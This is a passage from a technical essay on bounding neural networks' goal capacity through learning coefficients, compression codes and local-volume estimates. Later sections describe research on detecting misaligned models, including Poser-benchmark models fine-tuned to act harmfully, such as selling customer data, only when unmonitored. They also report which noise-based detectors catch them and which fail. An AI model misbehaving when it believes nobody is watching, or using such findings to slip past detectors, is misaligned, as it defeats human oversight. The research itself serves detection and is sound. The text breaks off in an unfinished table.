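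The bounds are tighter when the rank is higher. In a network with 6.9 billion weights, λ would lie between about 3.1 and 3.3 billion if the rank were 90 per cent of the weight count. If the rank were 1 per cent, λ could be anywhere from about 35 million to 1.7 billion, a factor of 50. The rank is also hard to compute, because rounding errors make it hard to tell a tiny curvature from zero. These errors affect the lower bound, since any nonzero curvature adds 1/2 to it, however small.

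Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) derives upper bounds from points where the set of best weights is smooth. A model's coefficient is the smallest value at any of its best weight settings, so the value at one convenient setting is an upper bound. The paper's bounds are tighter than earlier ones. But *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that such bounds can be far above the known values for some models, so it develops bounds for singular points.

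### Half of the effective dimensionality

For large networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−τK) times a bell curve centred on w*. K is the excess loss, the inverse temperature τ controls how strongly sampling favours low loss, and the radius r is the standard deviation of the bell curve. The estimate is τ times the average of K over the samples.

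This works because of the volume law. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Weighting this amount by exp(−τK) gives an average excess loss of λ/τ, so multiplying that average by τ gives λ. The calculation ignores the bell curve, whose influence near w* disappears as τ grows.

For an exactly quadratic loss, one can work out the estimate in full. In a direction with curvature μ, the excess loss is ½μu² and the bell curve contributes a factor exp(−u²/2r²). The draws then have variance 1/(τμ + 1/r²), and the average excess loss is half of μ times this variance. Multiplying by τ and adding up the directions gives

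estimate = ½ Σᵢ μᵢ / (μᵢ + 1/(τr²)).

This is half of N_eff with α = 1/(τr²). Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) state this identity in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* and credit the count to MacKay. The identity also explains the threshold, since raising τ or widening the bell curve lowers α and lets smaller curvatures count.

The four-weight network from the discussion of N_eff has a quadratic loss with four nonzero curvatures (100, 10, 1 and 0.01), so λ is exactly 2. With r = 1, the estimate rises toward 2 as τ increases, from 1.20 at τ = 1 to 1.49 at τ = 10 and 1.95 at τ = 1,000. More generally, at any minimum and for any positive α, half of N_eff is less than R/2 and therefore less than λ. N_eff thus errs on the low side, which is the wrong direction for an upper bound on goals.

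N_eff is zero at the minimum of the quartic loss w⁴ and at the crossing point of the product u²v², but sampling estimates of the local learning coefficient at these points approach 1/4 and 1/2 as τ grows. The estimate for the product converges slowly because m = 2. According to Ji and colleagues' expansion, it falls short by roughly 1/log τ, which is still about 0.07 when τ is a million.

The limit λ is invariant to rescaling, but an estimate at finite τ may not be. With α = 100, the quadratic formula gives 0.02, 0.33 and 0.50 for the two-weight ReLU network at (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01), while the true value is 1/2 at all three points. Lau and colleagues report verifying the invariance experimentally, so the effect may be small at the settings they used, but the theorem about λ doesn't guarantee that any particular estimate is invariant. Someone could in principle lower the estimated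 coefficient by rescaling the network after training.

Researchers sometimes measure one part of a network while holding the rest fixed, which can also change λ. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the loss is (y + x²)². Its low-loss region is a curved strip, so λ = 1/2 when both weights can move. If y is fixed at 0, the loss becomes x⁴ and λ falls to 1/4. The coefficient for part of a network therefore does not always equal that part's share of the total.

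Researchers don't yet know how much the non-quadratic behaviour matters in language models. Ji and colleagues examined Pythia-1B, a one-billion-weight relative of the Pythia model described earlier. They divided it into 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and measured each one on a bracket-matching task at 154 points in training. Within the region where the model's predictions barely changed, the first correction to the quadratic formula was about 0.03 per cent of the estimate at τr² = 10,000, so the LLC estimate there was effectively half of N_eff.

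The curvatures in these components had no gap between large and small values. As τr² rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, the quadratic estimate grew roughly as (τr²)^0.6, a factor of about 16, and did not level off at a value identifiable as λ. This evidence comes from one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that, at this scale, the published number may depend more on the chosen threshold than on the limit in the definition.

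### What a coefficient describes

The LLC describes a particular weight setting and data distribution, unlike classical measures such as the VC dimension, which describe everything an architecture could compute.

Two parameter settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients. Suppose a network outputs w₁w₂²x, the input is +1 or −1, and the right answer is always 0. The loss is w₁²w₂⁴. At (0, 1) and (1, 0), the network outputs zero for every input. Near (0, 1) the loss rises as w₁², so λ = 1/2, but near (1, 0) it rises as w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4. The invariance theorem does not apply because no smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss connects the two points. Two networks can therefore differ in λ because they compute a function differently, even if their behaviour and goals are the same. One could take the smallest λ among all the settings that compute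 the function, but this would require finding them.

The coefficient also depends on how the architecture turns weights into functions, so a complicated function can have a lower coefficient than a simple one. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w, between 0 and 1, that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Here f₁ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a complicated one, such as a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ = 1/2, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16 because the squared error rises only as w¹⁶.

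Lau and colleagues consider this example contrived, since the weights of a real network seem to work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions. They suggest that λ might track a more general kind of complexity in real networks, but leave this to future work. Until someone shows that it does, a low λ means only that a behaviour is easy for this architecture to implement, and it need not be simple in any other sense.

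The dependence on data is clearest in the earlier toy network that outputs ax + bz, where z was always 0 in training and λ = 1/2. If z is instead +1 or −1 with some small probability p, independently of x, and 0 otherwise, the loss becomes (a − 1)² + pb². The weights a = 1, b = 0 are still optimal, but their λ doubles to 1 for any positive p, however small.

N_eff, by contrast, barely counts the second direction, which adds only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ when α = 1 and p = 10⁻⁹. The low-loss region also resembles a strip until ε falls below about p, so an estimate of λ made at a larger tolerance would be close to 1/2. Ji and colleagues show more generally that λ stays the same if the relative frequency of every input changes by no more than some fixed factor. The limit λ therefore depends on which inputs can occur, while practical estimates also depend on how often they occur.

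The direction of the change in λ matters for bounding goals. With p above zero, the new data rule out every value of b except 0, which still fits the training data perfectly, and λ goes up.

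## Description length and compression

λ alone does not determine the length of a network's description, so researchers have to write down a code for the network or prove that one exists. They have done both, and the results differ by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Two-part codes

A two-part code transmits a dataset by sending a model, then the data encoded using the model's predictions. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in four, and the sender wants to transmit 1,000 tosses. Without a model, this takes 1,000 bits. If the receiver knows the probability of heads, an efficient code takes about 811 bits on average. The sender therefore uses fewer bits overall by stating the probability, but has to choose how precisely to state it.

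Naming one of 50 evenly spaced values takes about 5.6 bits. The stated probability is then off by at most 0.01, which adds at most 0.4 bits to the code for the tosses, so the total is about 817 bits. Naming one of only 5 values takes 3.3 fewer bits, but an error of 0.1 adds more than 30 bits to the code for the tosses. Naming one of 500 values takes 3.3 more bits than naming one of 50 and shortens the code for the tosses by less than 0.4 bits.

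Stating a coin's probability of heads imprecisely lengthens the code for the tosses by an amount that grows with the number of tosses n and with the square of the error. Four times as many tosses therefore justify halving the spacing between the probabilities that can be stated, which takes one more bit. Stating the probability thus takes ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. In a regular model with d weights, each weight takes this many bits, so the total is (d/2) log₂ n plus a constant.

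The minimum description length principle recommends the model that minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the data given the model. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lookup table of the data gains nothing, because it shortens the second description to zero but makes the first as long as the original data.

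### The theorem for singular models

Urdshals and colleagues extend the coin calculation to singular models. They measure a code's redundancy, which is its length minus the length it would have if sender and receiver already knew the true distribution. In the coin example the redundancy was about 6 bits. They prove that there is a two-part code with redundancy

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

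where λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. With base-2 logarithms the leading term is in bits. For a regular model this reduces to the classical result, (d/2) log n plus a bounded term.

The proof has four steps:

1. Sender and receiver choose a tolerance ε and agree on a finite grid of distributions, such that every distribution the model can express lies within a KL divergence of ε from some grid point.
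2. They give each grid point a code whose length depends on volume. If a sixteenth of weight space produces distributions within ε of a grid point, its code is four bits long.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, sends the code of the nearest grid point, and then encodes the data with that grid point's predictions.
4. They set ε to a constant divided by n. The mismatch then costs a bounded number of bits over the whole dataset. A finer grid would lengthen the first part without saving much on the second, and a coarser grid would do the reverse.

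The length of the first part is now the negative logarithm of a volume at tolerance 1/n, which the volume law gives as λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. The second step departs most from classical practice because it gives shorter labels to distributions that the architecture can produce in many ways, whereas a uniform code would give every distribution a label of the same length.

The λ in the theorem is the smallest local learning coefficient among the weight settings that produce the true distribution, so the setting that training found may have a larger one.

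Several assumptions limit how well the theorem applies to language models. The true distribution must be realisable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly, which is implausible for human text. The data points must also be independent draws, which successive tokens are not. Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window, 2,048 tokens for Pythia, as one data point. They call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language and note that their framework does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The proof also needs the analyticity and variance conditions from singular learning theory, and every outcome must have at least some fixed minimum probability.

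### The leading term and the missing constant

Published estimates of λ for the Pythia models are in the hundreds, for reasons that concern the sampler as much as the models. With λ = 300 and the 3 × 10¹¹ tokens of Pythia's training text,

300 × log₂(3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 300 × 38.1 ≈ 11,400 bits.

If a data point is a whole context window, n is only about 1.5 × 10⁸ and the leading term is about 8,100 bits. Either way, that many bits would fit in a page of English text. The network's file holds 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits, so a goal capacity this small would be remarkable.

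But the formula also contains a bounded term, which can be very large even though it stops growing as n grows. Suppose a toy network has d weights and multiplies its input, +1 or −1, by the sum of the squared weights, while the right answer is a quarter of the input. The weights start out equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius 1. The loss is zero wherever the squares sum to 1/4, which is a sphere of radius 1/2. Only one direction, towards or away from the centre, affects the loss, so λ = 1/2 and the leading term is about 19 bits at n = 3 × 10¹¹. However, a shell of radius 1/2 fills only about 2⁻ᵈ of the ball. With 6.9 billion weights, the volume-based code is therefore about 6.9 billion bits long, and nearly all of that length comes from the bounded term.

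This network's function depends on a single number, which another method could encode in a few dozen bits. The huge constant comes from coding by volume in this weight space. The theorem's volume-based code is therefore not always the shortest, and λ alone is not enough to calculate that code's length.

The proof also allows for a large constant. It compares volumes at tolerances that differ by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the minimum probability of an outcome, and this can add about λ log₂(1/p) bits. If an outcome is a window of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, then log₂(1/p) is at least about 32,000, and with λ = 300 the proof allows some 9.6 million extra bits. The true constant could be smaller, since the comparison may be loose.

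### Quantising the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether λ tracks compressibility in practice, mainly using quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels. They used Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000, and left out later checkpoints because training appeared to have become unstable. For each checkpoint, they chose the range of the levels to minimise the rise in loss and found the smallest number of levels that kept this rise to 0.5 or less. They call this the critical number of levels.

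Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

Their theoretical argument predicts a different relationship, though. Rounding with spacing h divides the space of d weights into cells of volume hᵈ. If the largest tolerable cell has the same volume as the low-loss region, then hᵈ ≈ ε^λ. The number of levels per weight is about 1/h, so

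log₂(number of levels) ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

This predicts that the *logarithm* of the number of levels is linear in λ. The paper instead fits straight lines to the number of levels itself, although it describes a straight line as what the formula would lead one to expect. The high R² does not show which relationship is right, because a straight line would still have an R² of 0.98 if the number of levels rose exponentially and tripled over evenly spaced values of λ.

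The formula also greatly underestimates the number of bits needed. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so λ = 300 and d = 6.9 billion give 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, or 300 bits for the whole network. Rounding each weight separately requires at least two levels, or one bit, per weight, so almost all of the bits must come from the constant that the formula omits. Matching volumes also does not guarantee a low loss, because a long, thin low-loss region can have the same volume as a cubic cell without containing the cell.

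Another difficulty is that the estimated LLC and the critical number of levels both tend to rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that plotting the critical number of levels against the training step gives curves much like those against the LLC. Any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate, so the result is weaker evidence than its R² suggests.

Other kinds of compression gave less regular results:

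- **Quantisation with a fixed range.** When the largest weight set the range of the levels, the straight lines fitted less well.
- **Factorisation.** This replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. The size needed to stay within the loss tolerance mostly rose with the LLC, but for the 6.9-billion-weight model it levelled off late in training.
- **Noise.** Networks with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight. With noise of the same size on every weight, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights changed in size during training.
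- **Pruning.** Removing random attention heads and retraining gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

A training run in which complexity falls would be a stricter test. DeMoss and colleagues studied such runs in small networks trained on modular multiplication. These networks can show grokking, which means they memorise their training examples first and answer new ones correctly only much later. They simplified each network's weights as far as a loss tolerance allowed, then measured the compressed size. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their compressed size stayed high.

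Compressed size therefore distinguished two kinds of solution that both fitted the training data. DeMoss and colleagues report that their method compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than the general-purpose program bzip2, which would have shown no change in size. If the LLC followed the same rise and fall, a shared upward trend could not explain the agreement between the LLC and compressed size.

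### Generalisation bounds from short codes

A short code for a network can guarantee how well it does on new data. Take a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data. By a standard inequality, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on n independent examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Training, however, chooses the network after seeing the data, so the guarantee must hold for every candidate at once. To arrange this, give a network with an L-bit code a share 2⁻ᴸ of the total permitted failure probability δ. In a code where no codeword begins another, these shares add up to at most 1. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

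true error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this argument to probability distributions over networks. The code serves as the prior, so it must not depend on the training data.

With a million examples, a 10,000-bit code and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.059. A network with a training error of 3 per cent then has an error of at most about 9 per cent on new data. With the 1.1 × 10¹¹ bits of the Pythia file, the last term would be about 195, making the bound vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1.

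Compression became a way of avoiding vacuous bounds in the late 2010s. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Dziugaite and Roy with obtaining a non-vacuous bound for neural networks in 2017 by searching for a distribution over weights that minimised the bound. In 2018, Arora, Ge and colleagues published *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. According to Eamaz and Soltanalian's *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026), its central idea is that a network whose output is stable under noise can be replaced by a compressed one. Zhou and colleagues then used existing compression methods to get non-vacuous bounds on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. By 2022, Lotfi and colleagues had a bound of 40.9 per cent on the ImageNet error rate.

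DeMoss and colleagues credit Lotfi and colleagues with the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, in 2024, using models trained so that a small number of parameters determined all the weights. In further work, Lotfi's group used quantisation to obtain bounds for models as large as LLaMA 2. In 2025, Finzi and colleagues used four-bit quantisation to obtain bounds for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

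The newest method avoids coding the weights at all. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the information that a "student" network receives from a "teacher" while it trains. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the student, and then repeat the following steps:

1. The student generates many candidate batches of training data from its own predictions, using random numbers that both sides can reproduce.
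2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits only the candidate's position in the list.
4. Both sides train their copies of the student on the chosen batch.

Encoding the position takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, plus a small overhead. If the teacher is a fair coin and the student gives heads a probability of 3/4, this reduces the code length from 1.21 bits per toss to about 0.21 in a large batch. The method uses bits only where the teacher and student disagree, so it avoids encoding unpredictable details of the data.

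For networks with 100 million weights, this cost per token was between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of encoding the training data. Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach a given loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. At 20 tokens per weight, the code used close to one bit per weight, and the number of bits per weight fell as the networks grew. For models of up to a billion weights, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from idealised four-bit quantisation, which assumes no loss of accuracy. On web text encoded character by character, Qiu and colleagues guarantee that a 247-million-weight network's loss on new text exceeds its training loss by at most 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) per character.

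For models that use larger tokens, the formula for the gap includes C ln V + √(2C) and a term for the variance of the loss. V is the vocabulary size, and C is the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens. One bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight give C ≈ 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,257, the first two terms add up to 0.64 nats per token, compared with 2.03 at four bits per weight. The guarantee still allows a considerable loss of accuracy on new text.

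These guarantees usually apply to a compressed network instead of the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* criticises earlier work for requiring quantisation or compression first. Requential coding has the same limitation because its code reproduces the student exactly but the teacher only approximately. To learn the goals of an existing network, someone would have to train a student to imitate it, and the guarantee would cover the student.

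A guarantee also covers only an average over the distribution that produced the training data, so a network can satisfy it and still behave very differently on inputs that are rare or absent in that distribution.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models that receive further training from automatically checkable rewards. It encodes only the change from the pretrained weights, because a receiver who already has those weights needs nothing else to reconstruct the trained model. This is sensible for bounding how well the new training generalises, but it would be incomplete as a bound on goals, because any objective the pretrained model already had would add no bits to the description.

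### Bits per weight

An explicit code gives a valid bound on goal capacity. If an observer knows only that a network has a code of at most L bits, in a coding scheme fixed beforehand, then at most 2ᴸ networks qualify, so the goal capacity is at most L bits. The length of an actual code cannot underestimate the network's description length, whereas N_eff and the usual estimates of λ tend to be too low. The argument's second premise, that the measure bounds description length, is therefore true by construction for the network that the code describes.

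The table applies several rates to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, and the resulting numbers are still large. All except the file size are extrapolations, because nobody measured them on that model.

| What the bits describe | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| The 16-bit file | 16 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Weights quantised with minor loss of accuracy | about 4 | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| The most random data that training could store | about 3.6 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
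| A student network under requential coding | about 1 | 6.9 × 10⁹ |
| The term λ log₂ n alone, with λ = 300 | 0.0000017 | 11,400 |

The storage figure from the random-string experiments by Morris and colleagues is the most a network can store, and the requential result suggests that ordinary text doesn't use all of that capacity. Qiu and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size. Random strings and trivially repetitive ones both gave short codes, because neither contains much that a network can learn in a single pass. Images gave longer codes, and text gave the longest. The amount stored therefore depends on the structure in the data as well as on the number of weights.

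The requential code is about 600,000 times longer than the leading term with λ = 300, which is 11,400 bits. Some of the extra length may be waste. Qiu and colleagues note that their code never gets shorter during training, even when the student forgets something it learned earlier. But nobody has produced a code close to 11,400 bits for such a model, and until someone does, that figure can't be used as a bound.

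Codes for weights also use bits to record differences that don't affect behaviour. Eamaz and Soltanalian use fewer of these bits by pooling all the implementations that give the same loss on every input in a declared set. Suppose there are three equally likely implementations, two of which behave alike. Specifying one of the three takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but specifying the behaviour that two of them share takes only log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. The pooled code length is closer to what a bound on goals requires, because goal capacity is a count of behaviours.

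So far, the savings are modest. In small four-layer language models with four-bit weights, pooling saved between about 1,400 and 3,200 bits. In one case it lowered the guaranteed loss from 0.633 to 0.602 bits per prediction. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, Eamaz and Soltanalian identified 27,550 weights in the final layer whose signs can be flipped in any combination. Tests on 8,192 new passages gave an upper bound of 0.26 per cent on the probability that any combination would change a required prediction. This puts 2²⁷⁵⁵⁰ different files into one group, but removes only 27,550 bits from a description of several billion bits. The models described by the files in a group may also behave differently on inputs outside the tested distribution.

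### Simple is not the same as short

In the singular theorem, a function gets a short code because many weight settings compute it. This can happen when the network has learned a short program, which is how people often interpret a low λ, but it can also happen in other ways, such as through error correction.

Suppose a program reads a stored bit and outputs it, misreading the bit with probability u, where u is a nonnegative weight. If the loss is the square of the probability of a wrong output, it equals u², so λ = 1/2. A second program reads the bit three times, with independent errors, and outputs the majority. Its output is wrong when at least two readings are wrong, which has probability 3u² − 2u³. For small u the loss is about 9u⁴, so λ = 1/4. The second program has more instructions and takes longer to run, but the bit contributes half as much to its λ.

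The difference can exceed the amount that the extra instructions add to λ. If a program protects 1,000 separate bits in this way, its λ falls by 250. An ordinary unprotected bit adds at most 1/2, so the longer program would still have the lower coefficient even if its voting routine contained almost 500 of them. Similarly, in the compression experiments, rounding the weights introduces small errors, and a network that corrects errors can tolerate coarser rounding, however long the procedure it carries out.

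The counting argument still holds. If each of several functions fills at least 2⁻ᴸ of weight space, there can be at most 2ᴸ of them, whether they fill it through brevity or redundancy. But we can't safely infer from a low λ that a network's objective can be stated briefly. A network might pursue a complicated objective through robust, redundant machinery and have a lower λ than one that pursues a simple objective through fragile machinery.

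Training can also fail to find a short program that exists. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that there are training objectives for transformers whose best solutions compress any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the model's resource limits increase. In an experiment on an algorithmic task, one such objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

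## Local volume and its tests on misaligned models

The learning coefficient describes how quickly a region of good weights shrinks, but the constant it leaves out can make up almost all of a network's description length. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) try to measure the region's size. Their local volume is the share of weight space, under a chosen prior, that lies in a neighbourhood of networks behaving like the trained one, which is also the probability that weights drawn at random from that prior land there.

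A probability of 2⁻ᴸ corresponds to a description of L bits, so a smaller volume means a longer description. A measured volume would also bound goal capacity, by the same counting argument as for codes, at least for behaviour on the inputs that define the neighbourhood.

Scherlis and Belrose also hoped that local volume might one day help detect scheming and backdoors (hidden behaviours activated by a trigger). A network that predicts whether its misbehaviour would be detected does extra reasoning, which might take extra bits and so reduce its local volume.

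### Distances along random directions

The neighbourhood contains weight settings whose predictions have an average KL divergence from the trained network's below a set cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. Measuring the divergence requires inputs but no labels. It is always zero at the trained weights, so the method works at any point in training. The neighbourhood must also be a star domain, meaning that the divergence stays below the cutoff along the straight line from the trained weights to any other point in it.

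The simplest estimate takes four steps:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move the weights in that direction and search for the distance r at which the KL divergence reaches the cutoff.
3. Calculate the volume of a ball of radius r, which is proportional to rⁿ for a network with n weights.
4. Repeat this for other directions and average the volumes.

With enough directions, the average equals the volume of the star domain, but that volume can be infinite. In one set of handwritten digits, some pixels are blank in every validation image, so the weights that read those pixels can take any value without changing the measured behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose replace ordinary volume with probability under the bell curve used to draw the network's initial weights, and this probability cannot exceed 1. The unused weights then add almost no bits, although they would affect the output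 if those pixels were not blank.

### Why the estimate falls short

Raising r to the power n makes the estimate very sensitive to the shape of the neighbourhood. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a half-width of 1 along half of its axes and 0.1 along the others. Its volume is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. A typical random direction has roughly equal components along the wide and narrow axes, and the narrow ones limit the distance to the boundary to about 0.1407. Raising this to the power 1,000 gives an estimate of 10⁻⁸⁵², too small by about 350 orders of magnitude.

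Most other directions give estimates within a few tens of orders of magnitude of this one, so averaging a hundred of them barely helps. The average over all directions is correct because a few directions avoid the narrow axes and contribute enormous volumes, but these are so rare that nobody will draw one. With ten million weights and the same mix of widths, the shortfall would be about 3.5 million orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose find errors of millions of orders of magnitude in real networks.

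Importance sampling reduces the problem by drawing flat directions more often and then correcting for the bias. In the ellipsoid example, one could stretch each random direction tenfold along the wide axes, and after the correction every draw would give exactly the right volume. In a real network, one must first find the flat directions. Scherlis and Belrose estimate them from the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already stores.

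This raised the estimates for a 31-million-weight Pythia model to several standard deviations above most of the plain ones. In a small network with 4,810 weights, the diagonal of the Hessian worked about as well as Adam's averages. The full Hessian of the KL divergence hardly helped, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suggest that the flattest directions near the trained weights may not align with the longest directions of the whole neighbourhood.

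The estimate is very unlikely to be much too large, because by Markov's inequality the probability of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ. Even an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude, which has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would hardly matter when the answer itself runs to millions of orders. The result is therefore effectively a lower bound on the volume and an upper bound on the number of bits, which is the safe direction for bounding goals. The star-domain condition lowers the volume further, because it leaves out equivalent networks that only a curved path can reach.

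### 1.2 billion bits

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10 converts this to about 1.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 39 bits per weight.

At 16 bits per weight, the network's file holds only about 0.5 × 10⁹ bits, so this estimate is a worse bound on goals than the naive count. The estimate is too high partly because the method underestimates the volume. The prior may also contribute, because training can move weights far from their initial range. At the same precision, a weight five standard deviations from zero takes about 18 more bits to specify than a weight near zero.

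The choice of cutoff has a fairly small effect on the estimate when measured in bits. For most of the cutoffs ε that Scherlis and Belrose tried on Pythia, the estimated volume was roughly proportional to ε^(n/2), so making the cutoff ten times stricter would add about 51 million bits, or 4 per cent of the total.

A quadratic bowl with no flat directions would give an exponent of n/2, and published learning coefficients are much lower. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the training loss, or from the bell-curve prior. But the estimator itself could also produce this exponent. Along any line where the divergence rises quadratically, r is proportional to √ε, so rⁿ is proportional to ε^(n/2) whatever the shape of the whole region. In the two-weight valley (u + v)², almost every sampled direction would give an exponent of 1, although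 the true exponent is 1/2. The n/2 slope is therefore weak evidence about the true geometry.

Comparisons between networks may be more informative than the totals. During Pythia's training, local volume dropped rapidly at first and then fell smoothly, roughly exponentially, as one would expect of a network taking in information from its data.

### Overfit networks and better-trained ones

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that encouraged poor performance on a separate set of images. The poisoned classifier still fitted the ordinary training data but generalised worse.

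By the end of training, the poisoned classifier had the smaller local volume, even when the volume was measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. This is the most encouraging result for detecting hidden behaviour, because the measurement did not use the images that would have revealed the difference. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and fell below the other only after about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images was also getting clearly worse.

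Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, confirmed the effect of poisoning with an older version of the method, which measures the volume of the region where the training loss stays below a threshold. Adding even about 3 per cent of mislabelled examples noticeably reduced the volume, but adding correct examples reduced it too. They compared networks trained on 60 images of handwritten digits with networks trained on all 60,000, measuring both volumes with the loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on more data had smaller volumes but classified about 98 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those trained on 60.

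A small volume can therefore mean either that a network has learned something harmful or that it has learned more of what its designers wanted.

Local volume can also disagree with compressed size. When Fan and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily while accuracy on new examples rose. On a similar task, DeMoss and colleagues found that compressed size fell as networks began to generalise. The description therefore appears to get longer during grokking when measured by volume, but shorter when measured by compressed size. The networks and tasks were not identical, but these results make it harder to treat both measures as estimates of the same description length.

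### Weight noise and activation noise

EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, later tested it on deliberately misaligned models. The models came from a benchmark in *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024), built from 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights. Clymer, Juang and Field fine-tuned each copy on about 1,200 role-play scenarios with two possible actions. Half of the copies always choose the benign action, while the others choose the harmful one when they are unlikely to be caught. For example, one model sells customers' data only if nobody monitors data access.

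Pairing every aligned model with every misaligned one gives 324 pairs. The task is to identify the misaligned model in each pair using only prompts on which both models choose the same action. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The best method that Clymer and colleagues report adds random noise to the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing an input. The noise shifted misaligned models further towards harmful answers than it shifted aligned ones, and this difference identified 98 per cent of the misaligned models. They say it is unclear why this works. They first tried adding a direction meant to represent the belief that misbehaving was safe, but subtracting it worked just as well. The misaligned models were also generally less confident in their answers, and comparing confidence alone identified 64 per cent of them.

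Local volume estimation is similar, except that it adds noise to the weights instead of the activations. If the misaligned models had smaller volumes, a given amount of weight noise should change their behaviour more. EleutherAI found that it changed their behaviour slightly less on average. The score was mediocre at separating the misaligned models from the others, whether high or low values were taken as the sign of misalignment. In the same experiments, strong activation noise did change the misaligned models more, as in the original study. Restricting the weight noise to layer 15, where the activation noise was added, did not remove the discrepancy, and neither did using the same measure of behavioural change for both kinds of noise.

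This is clearly a negative result for local volume as a detector, but part of the contrast with activation noise could come from the strength of the noise rather than from whether it was applied to weights or activations. EleutherAI scaled the weight noise to a small change in behaviour, such as 0.01 nats, while the activation noise separated the models only at multipliers of 14 or more. Clymer and colleagues had used a multiplier of 7 because their models began to break down above it. The two scales may not match exactly.

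A more basic obstacle may be that a misaligned rule adds too little information to a large network for local volume to detect. If LLaMA-13B needed as many bits per weight as Pythia 31M, its total would be about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. A rule like "misbehave when nobody is watching" takes only a few hundred bits to state in English. Even if the network needed 1.6 million bits to implement it, that would be about 0.0003 per cent of the total, and the spread between individual draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Poisoning an image classifier probably adds far more information relative to the network's size, which could explain why local volume detected it.

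### Anomalous answers

In its second test, EleutherAI looked for unusual behaviour within a single model. It had fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". A detector learns the model's normal processing from the "Alice:" prompts and then has to flag the "Bob:" prompts.

The researchers used local volume in two ways on Llama 3.1 8B. The first method estimated a separate volume for each prompt and treated small volumes as suspicious. The second measured how far the model's weights had to move in each of a fixed set of random directions to change the answer by a set amount, then flagged prompts whose distances looked unlike those of trusted prompts.

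The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| What the detector examined | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
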